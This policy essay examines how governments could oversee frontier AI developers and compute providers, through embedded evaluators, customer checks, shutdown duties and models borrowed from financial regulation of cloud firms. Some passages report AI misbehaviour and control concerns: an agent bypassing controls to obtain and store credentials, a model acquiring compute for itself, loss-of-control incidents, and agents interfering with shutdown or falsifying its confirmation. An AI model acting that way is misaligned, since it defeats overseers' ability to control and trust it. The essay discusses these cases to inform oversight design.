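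A remote team would miss some of what people say in person. An engineer might mention a worry at lunch that they would never put in an email, and an overseer who sits in on a meeting hears objections left out of the minutes. In September 2026, Leicht, a writer on AI policy, proposed that the US government permanently place a few people from independent evaluation organizations inside each leading developer. They would join its internal chat channels, sit in the cafeteria, look through logs and ask to speak to executives.

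Leicht's main argument is that the government should oversee the company that makes the decisions, not only its individual models. Leicht thinks many of the worst risks come from choices about how to set up a training run, which the company makes long before there is a finished model to test. Leicht also mentions that a week after GPT-6 Astra first surprised users, OpenAI revealed that it was already using a better model internally. A regulator that examined only released products would have missed that better model.

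Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to examine the whole organization, because testing one model or system in isolation can give a false picture of the risk. But they count computing hardware, along with software and management, among the sources of risk. This complicates Leicht's argument, because the company that decides how to train a model often doesn't guard the machines. For example, an evaluator at OpenAI's offices would learn a lot about its plans for a training run at Abilene but very little about who can open the server racks there.

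The other weak point in Leicht's proposal is the evaluators' limited authority. They could investigate and warn, but the government would have to decide each time whether to intervene. Leicht would prefer a law, but expects that for now the White House would have to call a developer and ask it to cooperate. That might work well with an attentive official and a company eager to cooperate, but this arrangement gives the evaluators much less power than Wills's supervisors would have.

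### Capture

This close contact increases the risk of regulatory capture, in which overseers come to serve the interests of the industry they oversee. Wills warns that the danger is greatest when companies can pay much more than the public sector, as AI developers can. The pool of experts is also small. *Trust but Verify (2026)*, a Carnegie Endowment report on how to carry out SB 53, lists its contributors' later jobs. One writer has joined Anthropic, an adviser has joined OpenAI, and another writer has joined California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports under that law. Such moves spread knowledge and need not involve favoritism, but an overseer who hopes to work for a developer has a reason to stay on good terms with it.

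Capture can also be social, since overseers who share an office and a chat channel with a safety team may start to see problems as the team does. Leicht counts evaluators' rapport with developers as an advantage, because staff would talk to them more freely than to government agents, but concedes that it also makes evaluators less adversarial. Leicht expects this problem to shrink once evaluation becomes compulsory, because evaluators will no longer need the company's goodwill to get in.

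METR's record is some evidence that an evaluator can remain critical even when its access is voluntary. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR concluded that the company had not adequately supported this claim. Anthropic still gave METR access again later in the year. But this is one evaluator and one developer, and a company that dislikes criticism can choose not to invite evaluators, leaving the public without a review.

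Brundage and colleagues propose disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods for people who move between auditing and industry, and standard contracts that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor. They also propose paying auditors in ways that make them less dependent on the companies they examine. (Several of the report's contributors work for organizations that evaluate AI models, so they have an interest in how this market develops.) Rotating audit teams would also help, although a team that leaves after two years takes its knowledge of the company with it.

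Government overseers also face pressure from politicians. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that officials at the US government's AI safety center had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The center is part of the Commerce Department but meant to be independent. Leicht prefers outside evaluators partly because they can work with whichever agency ends up in charge of AI. The evaluators would still depend on that agency to act on what they find.

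### How much do outside evaluators see?

According to the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), AI safety claims as of September 2026 rested entirely on tests by developers or by assessors the developers had chosen. That month, Anthropic offered to host outside evaluators and give them wider access to its information. METR's reviews of Anthropic give an idea of the difference access makes.

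METR had begun one of these reviews before the offer. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, which the reviewers could not check against the company's raw records. Anthropic also had the right to veto or redact the review, though it made no redactions. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", meaning a model's pursuit of goals its developer did not intend. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

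For a later project, METR had much more access but could publish less of what it saw. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so that it wouldn't help other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and describe in general terms the important evidence it had to leave out.

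The redactions are a problem if overseers are to do their work without seeing trade secrets. An overseer can often assess a safety test without knowing how the developer trains its models so efficiently. But to judge how fast AI is improving AI, the overseer may need the information that competitors most want. One solution, suggested by Brundage and colleagues, is to publish a summary or redacted report and give the full version to the company's board and executives and, in some cases, to regulators. The regulators would then have to protect it, and Wills notes that supervisors with such information would become a target for hackers.

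More access still leaves the question of whether the company is telling the truth. Brundage and colleagues distinguish four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much confidence an audit can give:

- Level 1 is the best of current practice. Auditors rely heavily on what the company gives them and can mainly judge a particular system.
- Level 2, the near-term goal for the leading developers, adds more non-public information, depends less on the company's statements and covers risks across the organization.
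- Level 3 would take still fewer of the company's claims for granted.
- Level 4 would let auditors rule out that the company had deceived them about anything important.

Levels 3 and 4 are not yet technically or organizationally feasible, so an overseer who works only at the developer cannot be sure of having seen everything, however good their access is.

Records from outside the company would help fill the gap. Suppose compute providers billed a developer for 200 million H100 chip-hours, but its job records accounted for only 190 million. At 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second per chip, the missing 10 million chip-hours could perform 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than the EU's threshold. The chips may have been idle, but the overseer would know to ask about those hours.

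### Bills to make access compulsory

By mid-September 2026, state legislators, Congress, the executive branch and the industry had all proposed forms of outside assessment (Center for Democracy and Technology, *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026*, 2026). California had just enacted a state registry of AI auditors and a framework for independent verification organizations, which assess AI systems and models (StateScoop, *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*, 2026). Developers and regulators can use a registry to find auditors, but being listed does not by itself give an auditor the right to enter a developer's premises.

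The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would use independent verifiers. Leicht suggested building a law on much of its wording, which includes the idea of an "imminent risk of catastrophic harm", but doubted that Congress would pass anything in time. Anthropic circulated its own draft, which leaked in October. Mowshowitz (2026) described the draft in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* as a variation on the FRONTIER Act, stronger in some ways and weaker in others. Mowshowitz was not sure the draft was better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law.

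The most direct attempt to place overseers at developers is California's ASSURE Act, or AB 1, which Bauer-Kahan introduced on December 7, 2026. Its strictest requirements would apply to companies that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development. The state would assign evaluators to work inside these companies, so a developer could no longer choose its own. Developers would also have to assess a frontier model for catastrophic risk before their own staff use it and before release. They would have 24 hours to report a critical safety incident, or one hour if lives were at imminent risk. The bill would extend the definition of a critical safety incident to cover the loss-of-control incidents of summer 2026 and strengthen protection for whistleblowers.

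The bill deals with several of the problems above. State assignment removes one source of capture, and the assessment before internal use covers models the public has never seen. The bill's scope still depends on a measure of computing. *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a reading of the bill's text, gives the threshold for a frontier model as 10²⁵ FLOP. Evaluators at the developer would be well placed to find out how the company had counted its FLOP, but they would need the compute providers' records to check the total.

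The bill would also let state officials stop the training of a model in an emergency, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *California lawmakers introduce Assure Act to place auditors inside AI firms* (2026), which summarizes reporting by the Wall Street Journal. Bauer-Kahan's office describes the power more broadly, saying the Office of Emergency Services could issue orders to contain a critical safety incident or to make a company disclose information about one. Embedded evaluators could tell the state which of a developer's many jobs was the dangerous one, so that it would not have to stop them all.

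Josh Becker introduced a more aggressive bill, SB 27, the same day. Mowshowitz reports that it would limit the share of a developer's computing that goes to AI research and development, and make the developer wait before using a new model for that research. A data center operator could help establish the developer's total computing, but only the developer's job records and staff could reliably show which hours counted as research. Even the staff might disagree about how to count an agent's work fixing a bug in software that the company uses for both research and other work.

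## What duties do compute providers have towards AI regulators?

A regulator that wants to check a developer's chip-hours has to get the figures from a compute provider, such as Oracle or Amazon. Heim and colleagues propose giving these companies a permanent role as regulatory intermediaries, rather than just having them hand over records when an official asks. Regulatory intermediaries are private companies that do part of a regulator's work on their own customers. Airlines already do this by maintaining security plans, keeping passenger records, checking passengers' identities and refusing to board some of them.

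### Four roles

The four roles that Heim and colleagues suggest for compute providers match those airline duties fairly closely. The first is securer, and a provider in this role would, for example, have to meet a government security standard in every hall that holds a frontier model's weights. Oracle would have to pay for guards, searches and network controls at Abilene, and its technicians would work more slowly. The role also includes protecting finished models from attacks that interrupt them, because dozens of critical services might depend on the same model.

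As a record keeper, a provider might have to record how many chip-hours each large customer uses, along with the real person or company behind the account, and keep those records for several years. This should be cheap, since the provider needs most of the data for billing anyway. Noticing that several accounts belong to the same customer is harder. Heim and colleagues treat reporting as a separate duty, so a law could require a provider to keep records without routinely sending any to the government. Investigators could then request them after an incident to find out who had rented the machines.

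A provider acting as a verifier compares what customers declare with what they do. If a developer's declared training runs accounted for far less computing than it had rented, the provider would need staff who can ask about the gap and judge the answer, which takes more skill than storing billing records.

An enforcer limits or cuts off a customer's computing. For example, a provider might have to refuse chips to a developer that lacks a required license, or disable a model that spreads like a computer worm. It would need a way to stop one customer's jobs without stopping everyone else's. It would probably also want legal protection, because a developer could sue for a lot of money if the provider stopped its run by mistake.

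Cloud companies have some experience with such duties. Laws against child sexual abuse material require them to report it, and European data protection law restricts how they handle personal data. Heim and colleagues want the AI duties to supplement the regulation of developers, with the compute provider as a first line of detection.

### From a proposal to a vetoed bill

The most developed part of this plan is the know-your-customer check, a duty to establish who a customer is, and sometimes what they will use the service for, before and while serving them. The idea comes from banking, and Microsoft was an early advocate of using it for AI. Its president, Brad Smith, told a US Senate subcommittee in September 2023 that developers should have to know "their customer, their cloud, and their content" (Smith, 2023).

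A month later, *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) laid out a scheme for the US. At the time, American cloud companies had no duty to verify a customer's identity before renting out advanced AI chips. The government would set a threshold in total operations, and for customers above it, the provider would collect identifying information, look for signs of fraud and keep records. The provider would report any customer that matched a high-risk profile written by the government, and the government could tell it to deny that customer access.

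Egan and Heim left out the computing that runs finished models, which is harder to defend now that reinforcement learning consists largely of inference. In a footnote, they mention that an AI model might try to acquire more computing for itself, and suggest checking that whoever rents the chips is a legitimate legal entity. After the loss-of-control incidents of summer 2026, that risk now looks like a practical reason for identity checks.

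In Executive Order 14110, President Biden required developers to report their largest training runs and told the Commerce Department to write rules for cloud companies. The department proposed those rules in January 2024. US providers and their foreign resellers would have had to run customer identification programs, which meant collecting names, addresses, payment details and internet addresses, and working out which customers were foreign. If a foreign customer trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks, the provider would have had 15 days to report it.

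The government would have learned little about the leading American developers from the proposed rule. The rule would not have required a provider to report OpenAI's training runs once the provider had established that OpenAI was a US company. Heim and colleagues therefore recommended that providers also record and validate domestic customers whose computing reached frontier levels.

California's SB 1047, an AI safety bill that the legislature passed in August 2024, would have covered customers of any nationality. Its duties applied to anyone who operated a computing cluster, whenever a customer used enough computing to train a "covered model". For most purposes, that was a model that took more than 10²⁶ FLOP and cost more than $100 million to train. The operator would have had to:

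- identify the customer, its means of payment and its business purpose;
- assess whether the customer intended to train a covered model;
- validate this information again before each repeated use on that scale;
- log the internet addresses from which the customer connected, with dates and times;
- keep records of these steps for seven years and give them to the state's attorney general on request;
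- be able to shut down promptly everything the customer was using to train or run models.

The bill counted machines as a cluster if fast data center links connected them and their combined top speed was at least 10²⁰ operations a second. That is the speed of 100,000 H100s, enough for a 10²⁶ FLOP run in about a month. The bill did not specify a number format, so a regulator could have argued that 50,000 H100s counted as a cluster because they run faster with 8-bit numbers.

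Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, objecting that it focused on the largest and most expensive models when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, puts its safety duties on developers and has no counterpart to the list above.

### What is in force in December 2026

President Trump revoked Biden's Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, before the Commerce Department had made its cloud rule final. This removed the basis for reporting foreign training runs, but not for the identity checks, which rested on an order Trump had signed in January 2021. Biden's order had also told companies to report the location and computing power of their largest clusters, so the government lost a possible source of information about sites.

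US cloud companies still appear to have no general duty to identify their AI customers or report large training runs. AsiaOne's *Microsoft president urges mandatory safety testing for advanced AI* (2026) reports that on December 8, 2026, Smith renewed the call for the government to require customer checks, which he would have little reason to do if the law already required them. Six leading AI companies agreed to a set of safety standards in September 2026, which Trump called "morally binding", but the standards are voluntary.

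Compute providers face export controls, and a November 2026 rule extends these to some chips that Chinese companies use remotely. These controls give a provider a strong reason to find out whether a customer is Chinese, but not what an American customer is training. The EU's AI Act puts its duties for the largest general-purpose models on the developers, and does not require the companies that rent chips to them to report on their training runs.

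### Microsoft's proposal

Smith's call accompanied a Microsoft white paper, *AI Safety Can’t Wait* (2026), which recommends customer checks at several points between the chip and the final user. The checks would be triggered by access to "frontier-scale compute", for which the paper's executive summary gives no figure in FLOP or chip-hours, or by elevated access to high-risk capabilities, such as might come from a model with some of its cybersecurity safeguards switched off. A customer could trigger the second kind of check while using very little compute.

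A provider would have to establish who is obtaining the access and who ultimately controls it. If a newly founded company in Singapore ordered 50,000 chips, its registration papers would not be enough, because someone else might own or direct the company. After granting access, the provider would also watch for signs that the customer was evading the rules or seriously misusing the service, or that an intruder had taken over the account. *Microsoft AI Safety Can't Wait*, a summary of Smith's accompanying blog post by the IT company KBY Technologies, adds that Microsoft modeled the checks on anti-money-laundering rules and that they would cover intermediaries. Microsoft says it already makes such checks on Foundry, its platform for building AI applications.

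Microsoft wants cloud companies to be required to flag potentially suspicious activity. Providers would have to judge what is suspicious unless the law defined it, whereas Egan and Heim's plan would have them report customers who match a government profile. Microsoft also wants mandatory reports of critical incidents. According to KBY, The Next Web reports a deadline of 72 hours after a company confirms the incident, three times as long as California's ASSURE Act would allow in ordinary cases.

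*Microsoft says 'AI is slipping beyond our control', seeks a safety law* (Constantin, 2026) reports that government testing would apply only at the "true frontier" and that Microsoft wants to exempt open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, from that testing. But Smith presented customer checks as an extra layer of protection for open-weight models, according to The News International's *Microsoft urges US cloud providers to screen AI customers* (2026). This makes some sense, because the developer of an open-weight model can't withdraw it from someone who has a copy, but a cloud company can stop renting that person chips. However, the checks would miss people who run a small model on their own machines.

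As one of the largest sellers of computing, Microsoft has a financial interest in the design of these rules. The News International notes that open-weight models create a commercial opportunity for cloud companies by increasing demand for computing beyond a few large developers. A plan that spares these models from testing but makes their users pass a check at the cloud company would suit Microsoft. Microsoft also has a stake in the developers the testing would cover, since it has invested billions of dollars in OpenAI and agreed in November 2025 to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic.

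Endicott (2026) writes in *Microsoft doesn't follow the AI safety rules it just pitched to Congress* that Microsoft's push looks like "pulling up the ladder on smaller rivals". Microsoft can indeed afford a compliance department more easily than a new cloud company can. Microsoft responds that large providers should share their tools with smaller ones. The burden would also depend on the kind of business. Volta, the start-up that signed a $10 billion contract with Anthropic, could easily identify Anthropic as its customer, but a small provider with hundreds of customers near the threshold would have a harder time.

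Other parts of the plan would restrict Microsoft itself, so the company probably isn't just trying to sell more chip-hours. Smith wants lawmakers to consider limiting how much computing private companies use at the frontier. He told CNBC that by 2029 or 2030 such computing might belong in a national laboratory rather than at a company like Microsoft.

Smith hopes for a bipartisan law in the first half of 2027. KBY, drawing on The Next Web and the Financial Times, considers this unlikely because the Trump administration opposes AI regulation and the president would probably veto such a bill.

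### Objections

Customers may not want their cloud company to report on them. Data on a developer's chip-hours could show a competitor when the developer began a large project, and a foreign ministry might not rent American computers if the US government received data about its work. Heim and colleagues reply that billing and basic technical data are enough, and that the duties would apply to a few very large customers. This is convincing if providers report customers who cross a fixed threshold, but less so if they must report suspicious activity. A provider that could be fined for missing something, but not for a false alarm, would have good reason to examine its customers closely and report too much.

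A threshold in FLOP can also become outdated in two ways. If better methods halved the computing needed for a given capability every year, a model that took 10²⁶ FLOP in 2023 would take 1.25 × 10²⁵ in 2026, and its developer would no longer need to pass a check. Chips also become cheaper, so more companies with harmless projects would cross the threshold. Egan and Heim want the government to reassess the threshold periodically in consultation with industry. That could work if officials act quickly, but until the threshold changes, a developer can plan its runs around it.

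The Carnegie Endowment (2025) suggests that rules could instead depend on how much a company spends each year on AI research or computing. Compute providers could help apply such a rule because they bill in dollars. At $1.25 billion a month, SpaceX's bill to Anthropic passes $100 million in less than three days. But a bill doesn't separate computing used for research from computing used to serve customers.

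With either measure, a customer could stay below the threshold by using several providers. For example, four companies could each supply 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, for a total of 1.2 × 10²⁶, without any of them seeing a customer above 10²⁶. Egan and Heim want providers to cooperate with one another and with the government to prevent this, and ask for guidance on how competitors can share the information this requires without breaking antitrust law. Sending the figures to a government office that adds them up would avoid most of the antitrust problem.

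Strict rules in one country could also drive business to another. Egan and Heim make this argument against a complete ban on Chinese access to US clouds. They expect that under a ban, American companies would lose customers and China would be encouraged to rely on its own technology or find access elsewhere. They prefer checks because a cloud company can suspend a customer at any time, whereas nobody can take back an exported chip. Heim and colleagues concede that their scheme depends on other countries adopting it too. Microsoft therefore proposes a shared international baseline, with common triggers for closer checks and minimum standards for identifying a customer's real owner. However, a frontier developer would struggle to move quickly, since few places have a spare gigawatt of power and 100,000 advanced chips.

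I think the objection to making private companies do police work is more serious, because Google and SpaceX rent machines to Anthropic and also compete with it. If they could suspend a customer on their own judgment, they could damage a rival and claim to be acting for safety. They could also be too lenient with a valuable customer. A law could reduce both problems by having officials and courts decide on shutdowns and the company only carry them out. Smith, too, wants judicial review, and admits that government agencies may be slow, short of skilled staff or captured by the industry.

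Customer checks are of little use when the provider and the customer are the same company, as at Google, Meta and SpaceX. Epoch AI estimates that those three accounted for about half of the computing power that the five leading developers used at the end of 2025. Heim and colleagues want the duties to cover internal use too, so that a company cannot escape them by saying it has no customer. Google's cloud staff could keep records of what Google DeepMind uses, but if they found a discrepancy, they would have to report their own employer.

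### What a resident would add

None of these duties would require stationing an official in a data center. Heim and colleagues explicitly focus on the legal entities that own and operate data centers rather than the physical sites. Oracle's compliance staff, for example, could identify customers, file reports and answer the attorney general's questions from an ordinary office, and the regulator would know about the site only from what the staff told it.

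A resident could compare the paperwork with what happens on site. If the file names a small software company as the tenant, but the engineers who install its equipment work for someone else, the resident would have reason to ask who really controls the chips. Being on site would help much less with a tenant that never sends anyone there. The evidence about who owns the customer, and about suspicious cases the provider decided not to report, would be at the provider's head office. An official who wanted to review those decisions should work there rather than at the data center or the developer.

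The shutdown duty is probably the strongest reason to have a resident. A company can write a procedure for stopping a customer's jobs without knowing whether it works, and testing it in a drill is expensive. If a chip-hour costs $2, stopping 100,000 chips for an hour wastes $200,000 of computing, and restarting the run takes more time. The provider would be tempted to test the procedure on a few idle machines and report success. A resident could insist on a realistic test, perhaps during planned maintenance, and watch whether all the right machines stopped.

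Watching in person would matter more in an emergency that involved an AI agent. According to KBY, The Next Web reported that a Microsoft white paper describes a 2026 case in which one of the company's own agents, the Azure SRE Agent, bypassed controls to obtain and store credentials. An agent with the right credentials might be able to interfere with a remote shutdown or falsify the readings that confirm it. A resident overseer could go to the data hall with a technician, see the power go off and check that the machines had stopped.

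## How do financial regulators oversee the same cloud companies?

Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Oracle rent computers to banks as well as to AI developers, and financial regulators have already had to decide how to oversee them. A bank makes its decisions in its own offices, but it increasingly processes payments and stores customer records on a supplier's machines. A supervisor at a bank that uses Amazon can read the contract and question the staff who manage it, but cannot see whether Amazon's backup systems work.

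### Why overseeing the bank was not enough

Regulators started by holding a bank as responsible for work it outsourced as for work it did itself. In 2019, a hacker stole data on about 100 million people in the United States from storage that the bank Capital One rented from Amazon. The following year, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency fined Capital One $80 million for failing to assess the risks properly before it moved to the cloud, but did not fine Amazon.

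This principle gives each bank a reason to choose its supplier carefully and prepare a fallback, but it does little about many banks depending on the same supplier. A mid-sized bank cannot make Amazon redesign a data center. Each bank may also sensibly conclude that Amazon is more reliable than the bank's own servers, without considering what would happen if hundreds of banks lost access to Amazon's cloud at once. According to The Next Web's *The UK just declared Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Oracle ‘critical’* (2026), the UK Treasury found that two-thirds of British firms rely on the same four clouds.

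Contracts don't solve this either. They usually follow a "shared responsibility model", which might make the cloud company responsible for the building and the machines, and the bank responsible for setting up its software safely. The Bank of England's guidance for suppliers, *Operational resilience* (2024), points out that such a contract divides duties between two parties but doesn't address the combined effect of one supplier failing many customers at once.

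Supplier failures are common enough to matter. In the EU's first annual review of major technology incidents in finance, almost a third came from failures at other companies, including suppliers and other financial firms, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *ESAs issue first report on DORA major ICT related incidents* (2026). But two-thirds of all major incidents caused little or no disruption to clients. Regulators in the UK and the EU still hold banks responsible and have added direct oversight of the most important suppliers. American regulators have had similar powers since the 1960s.

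### The United Kingdom

British oversight of cloud companies took five years to set up. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for risks to the financial system as a whole, said in 2021 that existing powers were probably insufficient. Parliament granted new powers in 2023, the regulators published their rules in November 2024, and oversight of the first four companies began on July 13, 2026.

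Under the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000*, as amended, the Treasury can designate a supplier as a "critical third party" only if it believes that a failure or disruption of the supplier's services could threaten the stability of the UK financial system or confidence in it. It must consider how important the services are and the number and types of financial firms that use them. The company can object before the Treasury decides. Because the test has no numerical threshold, a company cannot avoid designation by staying just below one, as an AI developer might with a FLOP threshold. However, companies also find it harder to predict whether the test covers them.

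The government's press release, *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers* (2026), names the four companies as Microsoft Ireland Operations, Google Cloud EMEA, Amazon Web Services EMEA and Oracle Corporation UK. These are regional subsidiaries of American companies, but the regulators can also demand information from other companies in the same group. The rules cover critical services provided from any country, and a foreign supplier does not have to open a British office.

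In November, the Treasury designated five more suppliers, including BlackRock and Bloomberg, according to Wraight's *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* (2026). None of the nine designated suppliers is a specialist AI developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic. Parliament's Treasury Committee had called on the government to designate major AI and cloud providers by the end of the year, according to Linklaters' *UK designates four tech firms as critical to financial system* (2026).

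The Bank of England, its Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) share the oversight. A designated company must map the people, equipment and subcontractors that each critical service depends on, decide how much disruption is tolerable, and test whether it could stay within that limit in a severe but plausible emergency. It must also assess its own compliance every year, report serious incidents, and tell the regulators about important changes, including changes to the countries it provides the service from. It must rehearse its response to a major incident within a year of designation and every two years after that, and the regulators expect it to involve a representative sample of its customers.

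The regulators can demand any information they reasonably need for this oversight. They can commission a report from a "skilled person", an outside expert whom they either choose or require the company to hire. If they suspect a breach, they can appoint investigators. The act allows entry to premises under a warrant but gives officials no general right to walk into a data center.

They can also order a company to do something or stop doing it, with immediate effect if necessary. The company can challenge the order at a tribunal. If the order is meant to reduce a threat to the financial system, nobody can sue the company for damages for obeying it in good faith, unless obeying breached human rights law.

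The penalties for breaking the rules are less convincing. The regulators can publicly criticize a company, or restrict or ban its services to financial firms, but the act's penalties for suppliers do not include fines. They can impose a ban only if it would not threaten financial stability, and a company is put on the list of supervised companies because losing its services could do that. The regulators might be able to ban new contracts with Amazon, but it is hard to imagine them telling every British bank to leave Amazon's cloud at short notice.

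Day-to-day oversight relies more on documents and meetings than on inspections. The Bank of England's *The Regulators’ approach to the oversight of critical third parties* (2024) describes a yearly cycle in which the regulators study a company's self-assessment and test results, meet its staff, agree among themselves on the main risks and write to the company about what it should fix. They can also review one subject in depth, which may include a site visit if they think it necessary or helpful. The approach does not include resident inspectors.

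It is too early to judge the results. The first year is mainly for assessing each company's weaknesses, and the four cloud companies are less than five months into it. In public, Microsoft promised to comply fully and Google supported the rules on the condition of "effective implementation and meaningful industry engagement". Suppliers' interests were clearer in the earlier consultation, when they wanted to keep compliance costs down and financial firms wanted them to be more accountable and share more information, as Sims reports in *UK financial regulators refine resilience rules for critical third parties*.

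The FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026) states that, despite this oversight, banks remain responsible for checking their suppliers, managing the risks and planning for a failure.

### The European Union

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since January 2025. Under Article 28, financial firms remain fully responsible for their legal obligations when a supplier does the work, and each firm must keep a register of its technology service contracts. The EU's three financial supervisory authorities, for banking, insurance and securities markets, used these registers to identify the suppliers the industry depended on most, according to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025).

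Financial regulators designated 19 suppliers for oversight in November 2025. Insurance Journal's *UK Regulators Agree Deal to Coordinate With EU* (2026) mentions the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, as well as IBM and Tata Consultancy Services. Oracle, Equinix and Digital Realty are also on the list. Equinix and Digital Realty rent out space in data centers, so the list includes landlords as well as companies that run the computers, a distinction that matters at sites like Abilene.

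Each supplier has a lead overseer, the authority responsible for the sector that holds the most assets among the supplier's financial customers. The European Banking Authority was appointed lead overseer for all 19 suppliers, according to PwC Legal's *Joint Committee of the ESAs Annual Report 2025* (2026). It works through joint examination teams, which also include staff from the national authorities that supervise the supplier's customers. The teams therefore combine people who know how banks use a cloud service with people who examine the cloud company.

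PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers* puts the European authorities' staff for this work at about 30. That is fewer than two per supplier, and each supplier may have dozens of data centers. The NRC, by contrast, posts at least two resident inspectors at every nuclear plant. National authorities contribute additional staff, and the suppliers pay fees toward the cost.

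The lead overseer can demand documents, question staff and inspect offices, operations centers and other premises. It normally gives notice of an inspection but can inspect without it in an emergency. If a supplier refuses to hand over information or submit to an inspection, the overseer can impose a daily penalty of up to 1 percent of the supplier's average daily worldwide turnover, for up to six months. For a company with annual sales of €500 billion, the maximum is about €14 million a day.

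Inspections outside the EU are harder. Article 36 of DORA allows them only if work within the EU is not enough and the visit directly concerns services to European financial firms. The supplier must consent, and the lead overseer must notify the host state's authorities, who can block the visit by objecting. Needing such consent is a general problem for inspections abroad. To reduce the need for these visits, DORA forbids financial firms to use a critical supplier from outside the EU unless the supplier sets up an EU subsidiary within 12 months of designation.

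A subsidiary gives the overseer an office to visit and people to question, but the engineers who designed the system may be in Seattle. In *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list*, Clancy and Pielichata (2026) reported doubts about how much control EU regulators would have over American cloud providers, even though the list includes some EU subsidiaries.

After an examination, the lead overseer issues recommendations. The supplier does not have to follow them, but it must accept them or explain its refusal within 60 days, and the overseer can publicize a refusal that it finds poorly justified. The daily penalties do not apply to ignored recommendations. Instead, national supervisors use their power over the supplier's customers. They warn these customers about the risk and, as a last resort, can order them to suspend the service or end the contract.

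EU supervisors are now considering whether to oversee the companies behind the AI models that banks use. Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026) reports that officials at a meeting in Paris on December 2, 2026, indicated that specialist AI developers would probably come under direct oversight through DORA. Financial overseers would then go to a developer to find out whether banks could safely depend on its models. They might ask what would happen to a bank's fraud checks if the developer withdrew a model overnight, but they would have much less reason to ask about a model that no bank could buy.

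### The United States

American bank regulators have been able to examine banks' suppliers since the Bank Service Company Act of 1962, which Congress passed when banks were starting to send bookkeeping to outside computer centers. When a supplier does certain work for a bank, the bank's federal regulator can examine that work to the same extent as if the bank did it on its own premises. The regulator can do this without first putting the supplier on a list or showing that its failure would threaten the financial system. The bank must report the arrangement within 30 days of signing the contract or of the work starting, whichever comes first.

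The examination does not replace the bank's own checks. The three main federal bank regulators said in 2023 guidance that using a supplier does not reduce a bank's responsibility to operate safely and legally.

On paper, this is the simplest of the three systems, because regulators have the right to inspect a bank's work wherever the bank sends it. That right covers only the bank's work. An examiner could look at Amazon's controls over the servers that hold a bank's accounts, but the act would give the examiner no reason to enter a data hall that Amazon had rented entirely to Anthropic.

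### Keeping machines running and stopping them

All three systems are meant to keep financial services running safely. An AI regulator would partly share that aim, since hospitals and businesses increasingly depend on AI models, but it might also need to stop a dangerous training run. An overseer concerned about outages wants a second power supply and automatic restarts, but both could make an emergency shutdown harder.

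The two aims also conflict over how many copies to keep. A bank's data is safer from fire or flood if the cloud company stores it in three places. Extra copies of a frontier model's weights also protect the developer against losing them, but each one gives thieves another place to steal them from. An AI overseer who used a bank examiner's checklist unchanged might give a company credit for extra copies that make theft easier.

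Self-assessment also works better for outages than for undeclared training runs. If Amazon overstates how quickly it can recover from a power cut, the next long one may expose the mistake, and thousands of customers will complain. An undeclared training run may not inconvenience anyone. Banks also usually want regulators to find a supplier's weaknesses, because the banks would suffer from them, while a developer would want to hide an undeclared run.

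The biggest gap in this oversight is what customers do with the machines. Financial regulators want to know whether a bank's payment system will keep working, and they have no general power to find out what Amazon's other customers compute. British regulators can demand only information they reasonably need to oversee services to the financial sector. If they asked Amazon how many chip-hours Anthropic had used, Amazon could probably refuse unless Anthropic's use affected the banks.

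Financial and AI oversight overlap mainly on security. A weakness in a cloud company's server management system could expose both bank records and model weights. The British definition of a reportable incident includes serious harm to the confidentiality of financial firms' data, so the regulators already have reason to examine staff access and network defenses. But their findings would be less useful for a campus built for AI, which may have different equipment and no bank tenants.

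### What could carry over to AI

The contract register may be the easiest tool to copy. If every frontier developer had been required to list its compute providers and data centers, and to report new contracts within 30 days as American banks do, a regulator would have learned about Anthropic's deal with Volta soon after the signing. The list should also name the building's owner and the company that controls access to the racks, because a contract with Oracle alone would not show who controls access at Abilene.

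Commissioned expert reports would help an agency with few specialists. It could send a security company to test the defenses at Colossus 2, or an engineering company to check the chip inventory. If the supplier might pick a lenient expert, it is better for the regulator to choose, as British rules allow. The agency could also use incident rehearsals, in the form of shutdown drills.

Other powers would need a new legal basis. Financial regulators can use their powers only for purposes such as financial stability, so a law would have to give some agency the task of overseeing frontier AI. The agency would need the right to see who uses how much computing, even when no service is at risk of failing. It would also need a right of entry if it wanted to station inspectors at data centers permanently. The law would have to protect providers that obey shutdown orders issued over threats other than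 financial instability.

A new law would also need to cover AI developers. The EU can pressure a cloud company by ordering banks to stop using it, because banks need a license and must obey. An AI regulator that found a data center protecting model weights badly could do the same only if it had the authority to order OpenAI or Anthropic to move their work elsewhere.

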